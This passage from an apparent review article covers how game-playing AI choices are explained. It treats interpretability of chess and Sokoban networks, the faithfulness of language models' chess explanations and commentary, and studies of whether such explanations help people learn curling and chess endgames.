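He used the logit lens, which feeds the activations after a given layer straight into the network's last step, where activations are turned into moves. The result is the move the network would prefer if it stopped at that layer. In most of the positions, the score of the forking move first passed a threshold just after the attention step of layer 5. In the example position, head 5 of that layer gave 23.8 per cent of the attention from the knight's square to the square where the knight would land, compared with 1.6 per cent if the attention were spread evenly over the board.

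In a later ablation over 100 forks, removing head 5 lowered the network's raw score for the forking move (before conversion into a probability) by 2.78 on average, while removing any other head in the layer changed it by no more than 0.14. This seemed to confirm that the head responded to forks. But Litman had already pointed out that it might be responding to the knight instead, because in every position he had analysed, the best move was a knight move, and one component of the head's attention had the shape of a knight's move.

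The last post, *Fork around and find out part 3* (2026), tests this with 250 positions in which a pawn forks the king and queen. Removing the head changed the score of the pawn's move by only +0.10. The head is therefore not a general fork detector, and Litman withdrew that description.

He then sorted other knight moves by whether the network scored them highly and whether they created a real threat. A negative number means the move's score fell without the head, so the head had been raising it.

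| Knight move | Average change in score without head 5 |
|---|---|
| Good, makes a threat | −0.67 |
| Good, makes no threat | −0.30 |
| Bad, makes a threat | +0.27 |
| Bad, makes no threat | +0.78 |

Litman now calls the head a "knight move auditor" and says its most distinctive role is to suppress pointless knight moves. This fits the table, but part of the pattern may come from how he defined the groups. He counted a move as good if the network ranked it first, and as bad if the network ranked it low and gave it a probability of at most 2 per cent. Any head with a strong influence on knight moves would tend to have raised the scores of the good moves and lowered those of the bad ones, because its influence partly determined how they were ranked. The difference between moves with and without a threat is harder to explain this way. The posts cover only the smallest version of Maia-3, set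 to imitate very strong players.

The explanation "the network preferred the fork because head 5 detected it" would have passed the ablation test on knight forks. It failed only when someone tested forks by another piece.

### Changing a plan

Damaging a component can lower a move's score accidentally. A more demanding test is to write a different plan into the network and see whether the program carries it out. Researchers have done this for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

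Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a model-free agent that had learned Sokoban and had no built-in search. They used linear probes to read from its activations where it would go and where it would push the boxes. They then altered these plans, including in levels designed with a shortcut, and the agent followed the altered plans.

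The probe and the intervention support each other because the probe's interpretation of the activations predicts what should happen after a particular change to them. If the activations only happened to correlate with the agent's route, changing them would be unlikely to send it along another specific route. The intervention is also close to what a counterfactual explanation needs, because it shows what the agent would have done if its plan had been different. However, Sokoban has no opponent, so the result of a plan does not depend on anyone's replies.

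### Solutions that disappear before the output

A network can also work out the right line and then play something else. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adapted the logit lens to read moves from the layers of the version of Leela's network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. Play became stronger when moves were read from later layers, but in many puzzles an intermediate layer preferred the correct move and the final output did not. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 such "forgotten puzzles", along with 23,601 that the network solved.

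Look-ahead seemed to work in the forgotten puzzles too. The landing square of the third ply still had an unusually large effect, and a probe predicted the third ply with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in the solved puzzles. In one mate in two, the network gave the correct move a probability of only 5.8 per cent. Setting the same weight in head 12 of layer 12 to zero reduced this to 1.0 per cent, so look-ahead was raising the move's probability even though the network preferred another move.

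Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe moves. In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent the network preferred a quiet move instead. To measure the preference, they took terms such as king safety from the hand-made evaluation of an old Stockfish version and calculated, for each layer,

preference = Σ π(m)·[c(after m) − c(before m)]

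where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, and c is the term in question. Suppose that one move improves king safety by 20 centipawns and another worsens it by 40. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a preference of 14 − 12 = +2 centipawns. A later layer that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a preference of 18 − 4 = +14. In Leela's network, the late layers did put more weight on the safety of their own king and on reducing the opponent's threats.

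This is only a correlation, so the researchers also intervened. They calculated how to shift the activations to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, and applied that shift to all 64 squares in layer 13. The network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles that had not been used to choose the setting. On 10,000 general puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Shifting the activations in random directions helped much less.

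The intervention is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to these failures. It is weaker evidence that a late override was the only problem, because with the same change the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles it had not solved at any layer. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism behind the preference. They have some evidence of where it acts, since the network still solved 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles after the last attention step. For those puzzles, only the final layer's remaining step could have changed the answer.

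Their result limits what we can infer from finding look-ahead in a network. When the network solves a puzzle, it may be right to say that it chose the move because it found the mate. In a forgotten puzzle, the same evidence of look-ahead is present, but the network plays a quiet move, and explaining that move requires identifying what outweighed the look-ahead.

### When the search overrules the network

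Leela normally plays with a search, so the network's preference is only one cause of its move. The preference enters the selection rule as P, and the network's value estimates enter through the averages, Q.

Sandmann and colleagues ran the full engine on the forgotten puzzles with different limits on how many positions it could search. They also built a version that took its move probabilities from the second-to-last layer but still took its value estimates from the whole network. The table gives the percentage of forgotten puzzles in which each version played the correct first move.

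| Positions searched | Normal network | Probabilities from the last layer but one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

With a search of one position, the engine plays the network's first choice, which is wrong in every forgotten puzzle by definition. A search of eight positions finds the correct move in more than half of them. One reason is that the network's value estimate is often better than its choice of move. In 97.0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the value estimate was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the network's preferred move.

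Comparing the columns amounts to an intervention on the whole engine. Replacing the final layer's probabilities raises the success rate by 21.6 percentage points in a search of eight positions, so the final layer often determines whether the move is right. In a search of 2,048 positions, the gain is only 0.2 points. A fault inside the network can therefore be a good explanation of a move played after a very short search but almost irrelevant to one played after a long search.

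Search can also replace a correct preference with a mistake. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) tested two older Leela networks on endgames with three or four pieces, for which tables give the exact result of every move. Search usually helped. In endings with a king and a pawn on each side, the stronger network made 20,884 mistakes in about 4.7 million positions without search and 423 with 400 simulations.

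In one of these endings, though, White wins by pushing a pawn to d4 and only draws by moving the king to b3. The network gave the two moves these numbers:

| Move | Network probability | Network value after the move | Result with best play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn to d4 | 0.356 | 0.105 | Win |
| King to b3 | 0.348 | 0.146 | Draw |

The network gave the winning pawn move the highest probability, but its value estimate was higher for the king move, and the search chose the king move in every test up to 1,600 simulations. At about 2,200 simulations, the search was deep enough to confirm the win, and the average value of the pawn move rose sharply. The engine played the pawn move from about 2,700 simulations on.

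A researcher who perfectly explained the network's preference for the pawn move, but studied nothing else, would still have predicted the wrong move for an engine that ran 1,600 simulations. Explaining the king move would require the visit counts and averages from the search, and then an account of why the network's value estimates were too high after the king move or too low after the pawn move. Jenner and colleagues found that their results on look-ahead also apply to the network's value output, so the same methods might help explain those estimates. But they explained one run of the network at a time, whereas a search evaluates hundreds or thousands of positions. Changing the activations at the root would not affect the other evaluations, so a test of the whole engine would have to make the change at every position in the tree, as Sandmann and colleagues did when they replaced the final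 layer's probabilities.

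## Do language models give their real reasons for a chess move?

A language model can write a move and a reason for it in the same text, but the reason may have had no part in the choice. A model that comments on another player's move usually receives only the position and the move. It can describe the game correctly, but it has no information about the computation behind the move. When a model explains its own move, the same network produced the move and the explanation, so its activations may contain some trace of the cause. QUEEN reads the activations of Leela's network as it writes, but chooses its own moves. Its explanations could therefore be faithful to its own choice, to Leela's preference, to both or to neither.

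A language model writes from left to right, so a reason it gives after the move can't have caused the move, although it may correctly describe what did. If the reason comes first, it is part of the input from which the model computes the move, so it may be a cause. A researcher can test this by changing the reason and checking whether the model then chooses a different move.

### Hiding the move

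Parfenova gave 200 endgame puzzles from Lichess to several language models, and studied the explanations from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini most closely. The model had to give a move and explain it briefly, as a calculation, or as a lesson. Depending on the style of explanation, only 42 to 59 per cent of its moves were legal, and only 7 to 10 per cent matched the puzzle's solution.

A program then masked each explanation by removing move notation and direct references to the move. A second model, the decoder, received the position and the masked text and had to name the move. Parfenova calls the success rate move recoverability:

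recoverability = moves correctly inferred / explanations

If an explanation contains the considerations that single out a move, a reader should be able to work back from them to the move.

When GPT-4.1-mini was also the decoder, recoverability was 0.38 to 0.40 for the move the model had played and 0.06 to 0.09 for the correct move. The explanations therefore pointed to the model's own move much more than to the correct one. With the same explanations, recoverability of the model's move was only 0.07 to 0.08 when Llama-3.3-70B was the decoder and 0.06 to 0.10 when Qwen3-32B was.

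These two decoders may simply be worse at chess. But GPT-4.1-mini also had an advantage, because it had already chosen a move in each position. It might choose the same move when shown the position again, without any help from the explanation.

Parfenova ran a control experiment to measure how much the explanations helped Llama and Qwen. It used 50 of the puzzles, with explanations in all three styles, and varied what the decoder received. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4.1-mini's moves that each decoder named.

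| What the decoder received | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Explanation without the position | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Position and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

For Llama, the masked explanation raised the number of recovered moves from 7 to 11 out of 150, a gain that could be due to chance. Without the unmasked text, both decoders also failed to return a readable move in about half of the cases or more. They could do the task when the text named the move, as the last row shows. The unmasked explanations mostly conveyed the move itself.

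Parfenova did not run this control with GPT-4.1-mini, so its recoverability of 0.38 to 0.40 has no baseline. The model might have named some, perhaps most, of the recovered moves from the position alone.

The masking was also incomplete. An automatic check of 60 explanations found leftover clues in 56.7 per cent of them, typically words about promotion (when a pawn reaches the last rank and becomes another piece). In an endgame with one advanced pawn, "promote" can be enough to identify the move. A stricter mask removed all the clues the check could detect, and Llama's rate stayed at 7.3 per cent. But a mask that removes every mention of promotion may also remove the real reason for a move.

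### Explanations from other puzzles

An explanation can influence a choice even if nobody can recover the move from it. To measure this influence, Parfenova had another model, Qwen2.5-32B, assign a probability to every legal move in the same 50 puzzles, with and without an explanation by GPT-4.1-mini.

Explanations from other puzzles made the model worse at finding the solution. The share of puzzles in which the solution was among its three most probable moves fell from 42 to 26 per cent with brief explanations, from 40 to 22 per cent with calculations, and from 36 to 30 per cent with lessons. Masked explanations of the right puzzle did not reliably change how the solution ranked. Unmasked ones made the model 30 to 50 percentage points more likely to rank GPT-4.1-mini's move first, but no better at finding the solution.

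Changing the text changed the preferences, so the text is a cause of them by Woodward's definition. But these are the preferences of a model that read another model's explanation. The experiment does not show that GPT-4.1-mini's explanation influenced GPT-4.1-mini's own move, or that the explanation described what influenced that move.

### Why a recoverable explanation can be unfaithful

Deep Blue's rook move shows that recoverability and faithfulness don't always go together. If Campbell is right about the bug, "a bug overrode the search" is a faithful explanation, but no decoder could infer a rook move to d1 from it. A decoder could easily recover the move from an invented plan that fits only that move.

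Recoverability also depends on the reader. "The program played the move with the best worst case" describes the choice of A in the small tree. A decoder that can search the tree will find A, while one that can't will have to guess, even though the explanation is equally faithful in both cases. Parfenova therefore treats recoverability as a proxy for faithfulness and does not claim that it reveals how the model reached its move.

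Familiar chess terms can make a move easier to recover from its explanation without making the move better. In pawn endings, decoders recovered 55 per cent of the moves when the explanation mentioned a motif expected in such endings, and 26 per cent when it did not. The moves were correct 14 and 11 per cent of the time, respectively. In rook endings, decoders recovered more moves when the explanation mentioned an expected motif (52 against 40 per cent), but fewer of the moves were correct (9 against 14 per cent). Some of these groups are small. For example, only 27 pawn-ending explanations lacked an expected motif.

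Other recent evidence on whether written reasoning reflects a model's decisions is mostly indirect. Parfenova cites experiments from 2023 in which language models justified their answers without mentioning the features that had influenced them. Parfenova's own results from 2026 suggest that the explanations at least depend on the position. When one king or pawn was moved to another square, Mistral-7B changed its move in 96 per cent of the altered positions. Its explanations changed too, with an average similarity of 0.20 on a scale where identical texts score 1. Asking GPT-4.1-mini to calculate increased the average length of its explanations from 44 to 146 words but made its moves neither better nor easier to recover from the text. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) cites a study from the same year that extracted search trees from models' written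 reasoning and found "myopic planning". Researchers could use such a tree to test directly whether the reasoning affects the move. If a model writes that the reply b2 refutes move B and then plays move A, they could edit the text so that b2 is harmless and see whether the model now plays B. Parfenova did not run this test on the model that wrote the explanations.

### A language model that reads Leela's activations

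QUEEN combines Leela's network with SmolLM3-3B, an open language model with 36 layers and little or no chess training. Bhaskar and colleagues inserted 16 connecting blocks between the language model's layers. These blocks work like the attention heads in Leela's network, except that information flows from the 64 squares to the words that QUEEN is writing. Early blocks draw on Leela's early layers, and later blocks draw on its later layers.

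The language model first had to learn to interpret Leela's activations. The researchers trained the connecting blocks on questions that a program can answer exactly, such as which pieces would attack or defend d5 after a white pawn moved to e4. They added new symbols for the squares and pieces and left everything else unchanged. The trained model correctly answered 99.97 per cent of new questions about where the pieces stood, and 96 per cent of the hardest type, about possible moves and attacks after a given sequence of up to eight moves.

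It then learned the form of an explanation from about 8,600 examples by GPT-5.6-Sol. At this stage its rating was 1782. To improve it, the researchers repeated a training loop seven times:

1. The model analyses a position and suggests three moves. If Stockfish judges all three to be mistakes, Stockfish's best move replaces the worst of them.
2. The model analyses the position after each of the three moves. If it recommends a mistake in one of these positions, the loop starts again from there.
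3. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three analyses into one explanation of the original position. It has to recommend the move that leaves the opponent with the lowest evaluation, and its instructions forbid it to add chess ideas of its own.
4. A program compares the expected line in the merged explanation with the model's original line. If Stockfish prefers the new line at the first point where they differ, the explanation joins the training data.

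In the small tree, the analyses after A, B and C would evaluate the opponent's position at −0.6, +2.0 and −0.4. The merged explanation would recommend A and give b2, from the analysis after B, as the reason for rejecting B.

The final rating was 2697, a gain of 915 points. The rating fell from 2539 to 2434 in the fifth round, but each rating comes from only 32 games.

The explanations in QUEEN's training data summarise an actual comparison of three moves. When QUEEN plays, it writes one text from one position without repeating this comparison, so a sentence about why an alternative fails may be a prediction of what the comparison would find.

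One of QUEEN's sample explanations describes the general features of the position, names the queen move Qc2 as best, and then discusses the alternatives, e4 and a3. Because the discussion of those two moves comes after Qc2 is named, it can't have caused QUEEN to name Qc2, though QUEEN may have compared the three moves internally beforehand. The sample also describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, but Black's knights start on b8 and g8.

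### Do QUEEN's three tests measure faithfulness?

Bhaskar and colleagues evaluate QUEEN's explanations for accuracy, substantiation and coherence. They measure accuracy by QUEEN's chess rating, which depends only on its moves, so Leela's network would do well on this measure even though it writes no explanations.

To measure substantiation, Stockfish checks the expected line for mistakes, meaning moves that lower the player's expected chance of winning by 10 percentage points or more. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, 68.8 per cent of QUEEN's lines contained no mistakes, compared with 66.9 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 65.1 per cent for GPT-5.6-Sol. On 1,000 ordinary positions, the figures were 66.6, 63.0 and 61.5 per cent respectively. A line without mistakes justifies the move, but QUEEN may have chosen the move for another reason.

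GPT-5.6-Sol graded the text's coherence from 1 to 5, using Stockfish's analysis as a reference. QUEEN scored 3.51 for the moves and variations it discussed, the same as GPT-5.6-Sol's own explanations. It scored only 2.76 for its use of concepts such as forks and outposts, against 3.61 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 3.30 for Gemini. GPT-5.6-Sol was grading its own explanations too, which may have raised its scores. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that when QUEEN misnames a motif, the merging step can carry the error into the next round of training.

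None of these tests measures whether an explanation is faithful to Leela's network, or to QUEEN's own choice. Two further experiments come closer. In the first, the researchers replaced Leela with a written list of the pieces and their squares, and trained the language model as before, up to the examples by GPT-5.6-Sol. The share of puzzles in which its first move was not a mistake fell from 73.9 to 9.7 per cent. QUEEN's play therefore depends on what it reads from Leela, but the result doesn't show that the reasons it writes are the ones that determined its moves.

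In the second, Bhaskar and colleagues wanted to rule out that QUEEN takes Leela's preferred move and invents a justification for it. They chose 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value. QUEEN played Leela's choice in 46.2 per cent of them, another of Leela's top five moves in 39.1 per cent, and a move outside the top five in 14.7 per cent. QUEEN therefore does more than copy Leela, but it could still be inventing justifications for its own moves. In the 53.8 per cent of positions where the two disagree, QUEEN's explanation is for a different move, so it cannot explain why Leela preferred its own.

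A variant of QUEEN shows that even in the training data, the stated reasons for a choice can differ from the actual ones. Its first explanations came from templates instead of GPT-5.6-Sol. Stockfish's neural network evaluated the positions in a short search, and a stronger Stockfish search checked and corrected the lines. The templates then described the largest changes in hand-made features, such as king safety. An explanation could therefore cite king safety for a preference that came from a network with no separate term for it. After three rounds of the loop, this variant was rated 2497, compared with 2346 for the main version at the same stage, so a high rating is weak evidence that a model's stated reasons are the ones behind its moves.

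Patching could directly test whether an explanation gives the real reason for a move. In the puzzle that Jenner and colleagues studied, a knight sacrifice on g6 lets a rook give mate on h4. Suppose that QUEEN plays the knight move and explains it by the mate. A researcher could replace Leela's activations on h4 with those from a position without the mate, then run QUEEN again. If QUEEN no longer played the knight move or mentioned the mate, that would support its original explanation. If it still played the knight move but no longer cited the mate, or still cited the mate but played another move, the explanation and the choice would depend on different information.

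### Checking commentary against the board

When a model comments on another player's move, one can at least check whether the comment is true. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) built ACT-Eval to do this. A language model divides the commentary into claims, and each claim into parts. A judge, GPT-5.4, checks the parts with more than 15 chess tools, which look up pieces, list attacks, play out lines and consult Stockfish. The judge also checks stated connections between the parts, such as one causing another. A claim counts as correct only if every part of it is correct.

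In one example, a comment claims that moving the queen to e4 centralises it, attacks the bishop on b4 and prepares its entry along the e-file. The queen is in the centre, but it does not attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocks the file. The claim therefore fails because only one of its three parts is correct.

ACT-Eval also measures how many of an expert's main points the commentary covers, and whether it recognises bad moves. For the second of these, it converts Stockfish's scores into winning chances with the formula that Spinnato uses. A move that costs up to 10 percentage points counts as good, and one that costs more than 20 counts as bad. Hebbar and colleagues leave out the moves in between, which leaves 265, of which 41 are bad. A commentator who praised every move would be right 84.5 per cent of the time, so they use a score that gives no credit for this:

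F1 = 2 × bad moves correctly criticised / (moves criticised + bad moves)

Without tools, GPT-5.4 criticised 39 moves and scored 12.5 per cent, so it caught only 5 of the 41 bad moves (2 × 5 / (39 + 41) = 0.125). Criticising 39 moves at random would have caught about 6. With tools, it criticised 43 moves, including all 41 bad ones, and scored 97.6 per cent.

The table shows how access to the tools changed each model's commentary. Error rates are based on 325 moves, and coverage is based on the 125 with expert annotations.

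| Model | False parts of claims | Expert points covered | F1 for bad moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% → 9.2% | 44.6% → 44.0% | 12.5% → 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% → 13.4% | 45.3% → 58.3% | 22.2% → 93.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% → 7.5% | 58.2% → 60.9% | 22.2% → 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% → 14.4% | 30.1% → 57.2% | 23.3% → 64.3% |

Hebbar and colleagues ran two smaller models only without tools, and these had error rates of 44.1 and 55.5 per cent. All four models in the table made fewer false statements with tools, but even the best missed more than a third of the expert's points. Stockfish also supplied the labels, so the gains in judging moves mainly show that the models can report what Stockfish found.

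The true error rates are probably higher. Four experienced players checked 50 of the claims. When ACT-Eval marked a claim false, each player agreed at least 83 per cent of the time, but when it marked a claim correct, the players' agreement ranged from only 14 to 57 per cent. On 29 claims that all four players had confidently rejected, ACT-Eval missed 21 per cent of the errors, and the same judge without tools missed 48 per cent. Asking a language model for an overall impression is less reliable still. An earlier method of this kind gave high relevance scores to 39.8 per cent of 264 commentaries in which ACT-Eval had found at least half of the parts false.

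*ChessQA*, a benchmark by Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), tests the understanding of chess that accurate commentary requires. Its 3,500 questions range from listing legal moves to estimating Stockfish's evaluation. In the last of its five categories, a model must choose, from several similar comments, the one that belongs to a given position. Wen and colleagues found that the models of the time had weaknesses in every category. Choosing the right comment shows that a model can recognise a good explanation, but not that it would choose its own moves for such reasons.

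*GameCommBench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers commentary on chess, Go, football, basketball and the video game League of Legends. Zheng and colleagues break strategic commentary into statements and the logical links between them, and a language model judges whether the game supports each statement and link. A link fails if either of its statements fails. The share that passes, which they call "analytical faithfulness", measures whether the commentary is true of the game, regardless of how anyone chose a move. Six models averaged 0.25, compared with 0.78 for human commentators.

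These scores may partly reflect the judge's errors, since people agreed with 81 per cent of its verdicts on the links. More reasoning before the answer raised scores on a sample of chess and Go positions. Gemini-3.1-Pro's score rose from 0.21 with minimal reasoning to 0.53 with the maximum, but Claude-Sonnet-4.5's rose only from 0.24 to 0.25.

### Putting an engine's plan into words

A comment can be true of the game without showing what the engine would do next. Cui and colleagues therefore use language models to describe an engine's strategy, that is, the moves it would play against different replies. For each puzzle, Stockfish supplies its best move at every turn and the opponent's three best replies to it. A language model turns this tree of moves into a short text, and a player then tries to solve the puzzle using the text.

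Cui and colleagues call a description faithful if a player can recover the engine's moves from it. Unlike Parfenova, they leave the moves in the text, so they test whether the text conveys the strategy rather than whether its reasons single out a move. At each of the opponent's turns, they try up to three replies and continue with the one that the player handles worst. The player's score is its winning chance in the final position, according to Stockfish. The table gives the average scores of two OpenAI models, o3 and gpt-oss-120b, on 100 puzzles.

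| What the player received | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Position only | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Names of the puzzle's themes, such as "fork" | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| The engine's tree as raw data | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| A description of the tree, written by o3 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Stockfish's own play, for comparison | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The descriptions conveyed most of what the tree contained, but the theme names did not help o3. When o3 wrote a description from the themes alone, gpt-oss-120b's score rose to 0.48. Cui and colleagues found that the rise came partly from concrete moves o3 had added itself. A reader could easily have mistaken these moves for the engine's advice.

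Such a description consists of counterfactual claims about the engine, such as "if Black takes the knight, Stockfish will play the queen to h7". If the claims are right, the description is behaviourally faithful for the replies it covers, but it doesn't identify what made Stockfish prefer those moves.

The replies outside the main line are the hardest part to convey. In a second experiment, on 30 puzzles from a chess manual, o3 with a generated description reached the best possible score of 0.72 when the opponent always gave the engine's preferred reply, but 0.62 against the most awkward of three replies. Thirty students solved the same puzzles and averaged 0.60 and 0.51 with the generated descriptions. With the manual's own solutions they averaged 0.57 and 0.53, but the differences between the two kinds of explanation are small compared with the variation between students. With no description,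 the students averaged 0.45 and 0.44.

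## Do explanations help people play better or judge the program?

The titled players compared BinProp's explanations with others and said which they preferred, but a reader can prefer an explanation without learning anything from it. A better test measures what people can do after the explanation is taken away. People use explanations of game programs for three main purposes, and each needs its own test. A test of learning the game checks whether people choose better moves in new positions. A test of predicting the program checks whether they can name its move before they see it, even when the move is bad. A test of catching its mistakes checks whether they find more real faults without raising more false alarms.

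### Learning curling from a single shot

In curling, two teams take turns sliding stones, called rocks, along the ice towards a target called the house. After eight rocks each, a team scores a point for every rock that lies closer to the centre than any of the opponent's. Beginners often just aim for the centre, while experienced players also use guards, which are rocks that stop short of the house and shield the rocks behind them.

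Silva, Bowling and Lelis (2021), in *Teaching People by Justifying Tree Search Decisions*, tested whether beginners could learn such ideas from a program called KR-UCT. This is a Monte Carlo tree search for games in which players cannot deliver a shot exactly as they intend. It estimates the value of a shot a as

Q(a) = Σ K(a, aᵢ)·rᵢ / Σ K(a, aᵢ)

where the aᵢ are shots it has already tried, the rᵢ are their results, and K(a, aᵢ) is the probability that a player who aims for a will deliver aᵢ. A shot that works only when played perfectly therefore gets a low value if small errors lead to bad results.

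The program's choice in one early position served as the lesson. Each team had placed a guard, and KR-UCT had red send its next rock to the centre of the house, behind red's own guard. Red won 63.56 per cent of 1,000 simulated games from there. To justify the shot, the researchers' explainer, CFJ, shows similar shots that give red a lower chance of winning. It finds them with a decision tree, a procedure that repeatedly splits a collection of cases in two by asking a yes-or-no question:

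1. CFJ samples 10,000 shots that a player aiming for the chosen shot might deliver, and estimates the chance of winning with each.
2. It describes each outcome by yes-or-no features, such as whether the rock crosses the tee line, which runs across the middle of the house, or whether a guard covers at least two thirds of it.
3. It splits the outcomes by the feature that leaves the least variation in winning chances within the two groups.
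4. From the group that differs from the intended outcome on this feature, it picks the outcome that shares the most other features with the intended one. This is the counterfactual that the user sees.
5. It discards that group and repeats the process on the other one with the remaining features.

An example with four invented outcomes shows how CFJ chooses the first feature.

| Outcome | Crosses the tee line | Touches another rock | Chance of winning |
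|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | No | No | 63% |
| Second | No | Yes | 61% |
| Third | Yes | No | 52% |
| Fourth | Yes | Yes | 50% |

Splitting by the tee line gives the groups {63, 61} and {52, 50}, each with a variance of 1, for a total of 2. Splitting by contact gives {63, 52} and {61, 50}, with a total variance of 60.5. CFJ therefore starts with the tee line. It shows the user the third outcome, which differs from the intended one only in crossing the line, and reports that this lowers the value by 11 percentage points. CFJ then compares the first two outcomes and reports that touching another rock lowers the value by 2 points. Because CFJ has already discarded the outcomes that cross the line, the second comparison isolates the effect of contact.

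Silva and colleagues recruited 122 volunteers online, most of whom knew little or nothing about curling, and randomly assigned them to three groups. All read a tutorial and watched a video of a round. One group then saw only KR-UCT's shot and its chance of winning. The second also saw CFJ's counterfactuals. The third instead saw the same number of counterfactuals from a version of CFJ that picks uninformative features by splitting on whichever leaves the most variation. On the invented outcomes, this version would have split on contact first.

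Everyone then judged two possible shots in each of four new positions. They had to say whether the first was better, the second was better, both were equally good or both were equally bad, so random guessing would average one correct answer out of four.

| Group | Participants | Average score out of 4 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot only | 41 | 1.68 | 1.26 |
| Uninformative counterfactuals | 40 | 1.61 | 1.01 |
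| CFJ's counterfactuals | 41 | 2.83 | 1.36 |

The CFJ group's advantage over each of the other two groups would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.00001 and p ≈ 0.00002). The groups had done about equally well on earlier questions about the rules. The third group was a useful control because its members also read about features and winning chances, so the CFJ group's gain must have come from which features it saw, not merely from having more to read.

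Participants could also write their reasons. The CFJ group mentioned protecting rocks in 73 per cent of its 52 comments, compared with 38 per cent of the 61 comments from people who saw only the shot and 25 per cent of the 28 from people who saw uninformative counterfactuals. These comments suggest that the CFJ group had learned the intended idea, but they cover only a minority of the answers, and the people who chose to comment may have been more confident than the rest.

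The lesson was narrow. The researchers chose the training position because it contained important ideas, and all four test positions gave players a chance to hide a rock or to hide behind one. Participants took the test immediately, so the study did not measure how long they remembered what they had learned. Silva and colleagues point out that CFJ may not teach strategies that depend on several features together.

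CFJ does not describe KR-UCT's computation either. Its features come from curling manuals, while KR-UCT calculates its values from shots and their results. CFJ also draws its 10,000 shots after KR-UCT has made its choice. It can also give the wrong cause for what happens in the game. In one sample counterfactual, the rock would stop in a place no worse than the intended one, but it is more likely to hit another rock on the way. CFJ's text describes only where the rock stops, so the reader would attribute the loss to the resting place instead of the path.

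### Rationales for chess endgames

In Das and Chernova's study, endgame players gained a significant advantage only when they practised with reasons that covered captures, checks and checkmates as well as terms from Stockfish's evaluation.

The program decides which terms of the evaluation to mention after putting them on a common scale, using their averages and spreads over 120 random positions. If a player proposes a move ranked in the bottom third of the legal moves, the program gives a reason against it.

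Das and Chernova recruited 68 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They excluded eight who had missed a session or won every game, and divided the other 60 among four conditions: no help, the best move highlighted, the best move with reasons from the evaluation, and the best move with the extended set of reasons. On each of three days, participants played three games without help, three with the help assigned to their group, and three more without help. They always played White against Stockfish, starting from positions that White could win in fewer than five moves, and had at most ten moves to win.

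One measure was the share of games won, with draws and unfinished games counting as half a win. The other was the percentile rank of each move,

100 × (k − 1) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of legal moves and k is the move's place when Stockfish orders them from worst to best. With 21 legal moves, the best scores 100 and the second best 95.

The groups did not differ significantly on the first day. Over the whole study, players with the extended reasons did significantly better on both measures than players with no help. They won significantly more than players who saw only the highlighted move, but the percentile ranks of their moves were not significantly higher. With only about 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

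The extended reasons occasionally pointed out a checkmate less than three moves away. In positions where White can always win quickly, a player who learned only to look for checkmate first might improve a lot. A fifth group that saw the added reasons without the terms from Stockfish's evaluation would have shown whether those terms contributed anything. Without that group, the gain is evidence only for the combination of Stockfish's terms and the reasons that Das and Chernova added.

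Participants also rated, on a five-point scale, whether they had improved during each session. On the second and third days, those given the extended reasons rated their improvement significantly higher than those given reasons from the evaluation alone, although the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they played. The table of significance tests also shows that, on the first two days, people given reasons from the evaluation rated their improvement higher than people given no help, but the article's text contradicts this. Explanations may therefore make people feel that they are learning before their play measurably improves, so asking people whether an explanation helped cannot replace testing how well they play.

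### Finding new ideas in AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach some of the world's best chess players ideas that people did not have yet, unlike guards in curling or checkmate in chess, which players already knew about. They first described the work in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

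They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it by a vector v, a list of numbers that gives a weight to each activation in one layer of AlphaZero's network. Multiplying the weights by the activations and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. The linear probes in McGrath and colleagues' study of AlphaZero work in a similar way, but those researchers started from concepts that people had already defined. Schut and colleagues start from AlphaZero's search. They take the line that the search preferred and a line that it considered worse, and look for the solution to

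minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t) for every t up to T

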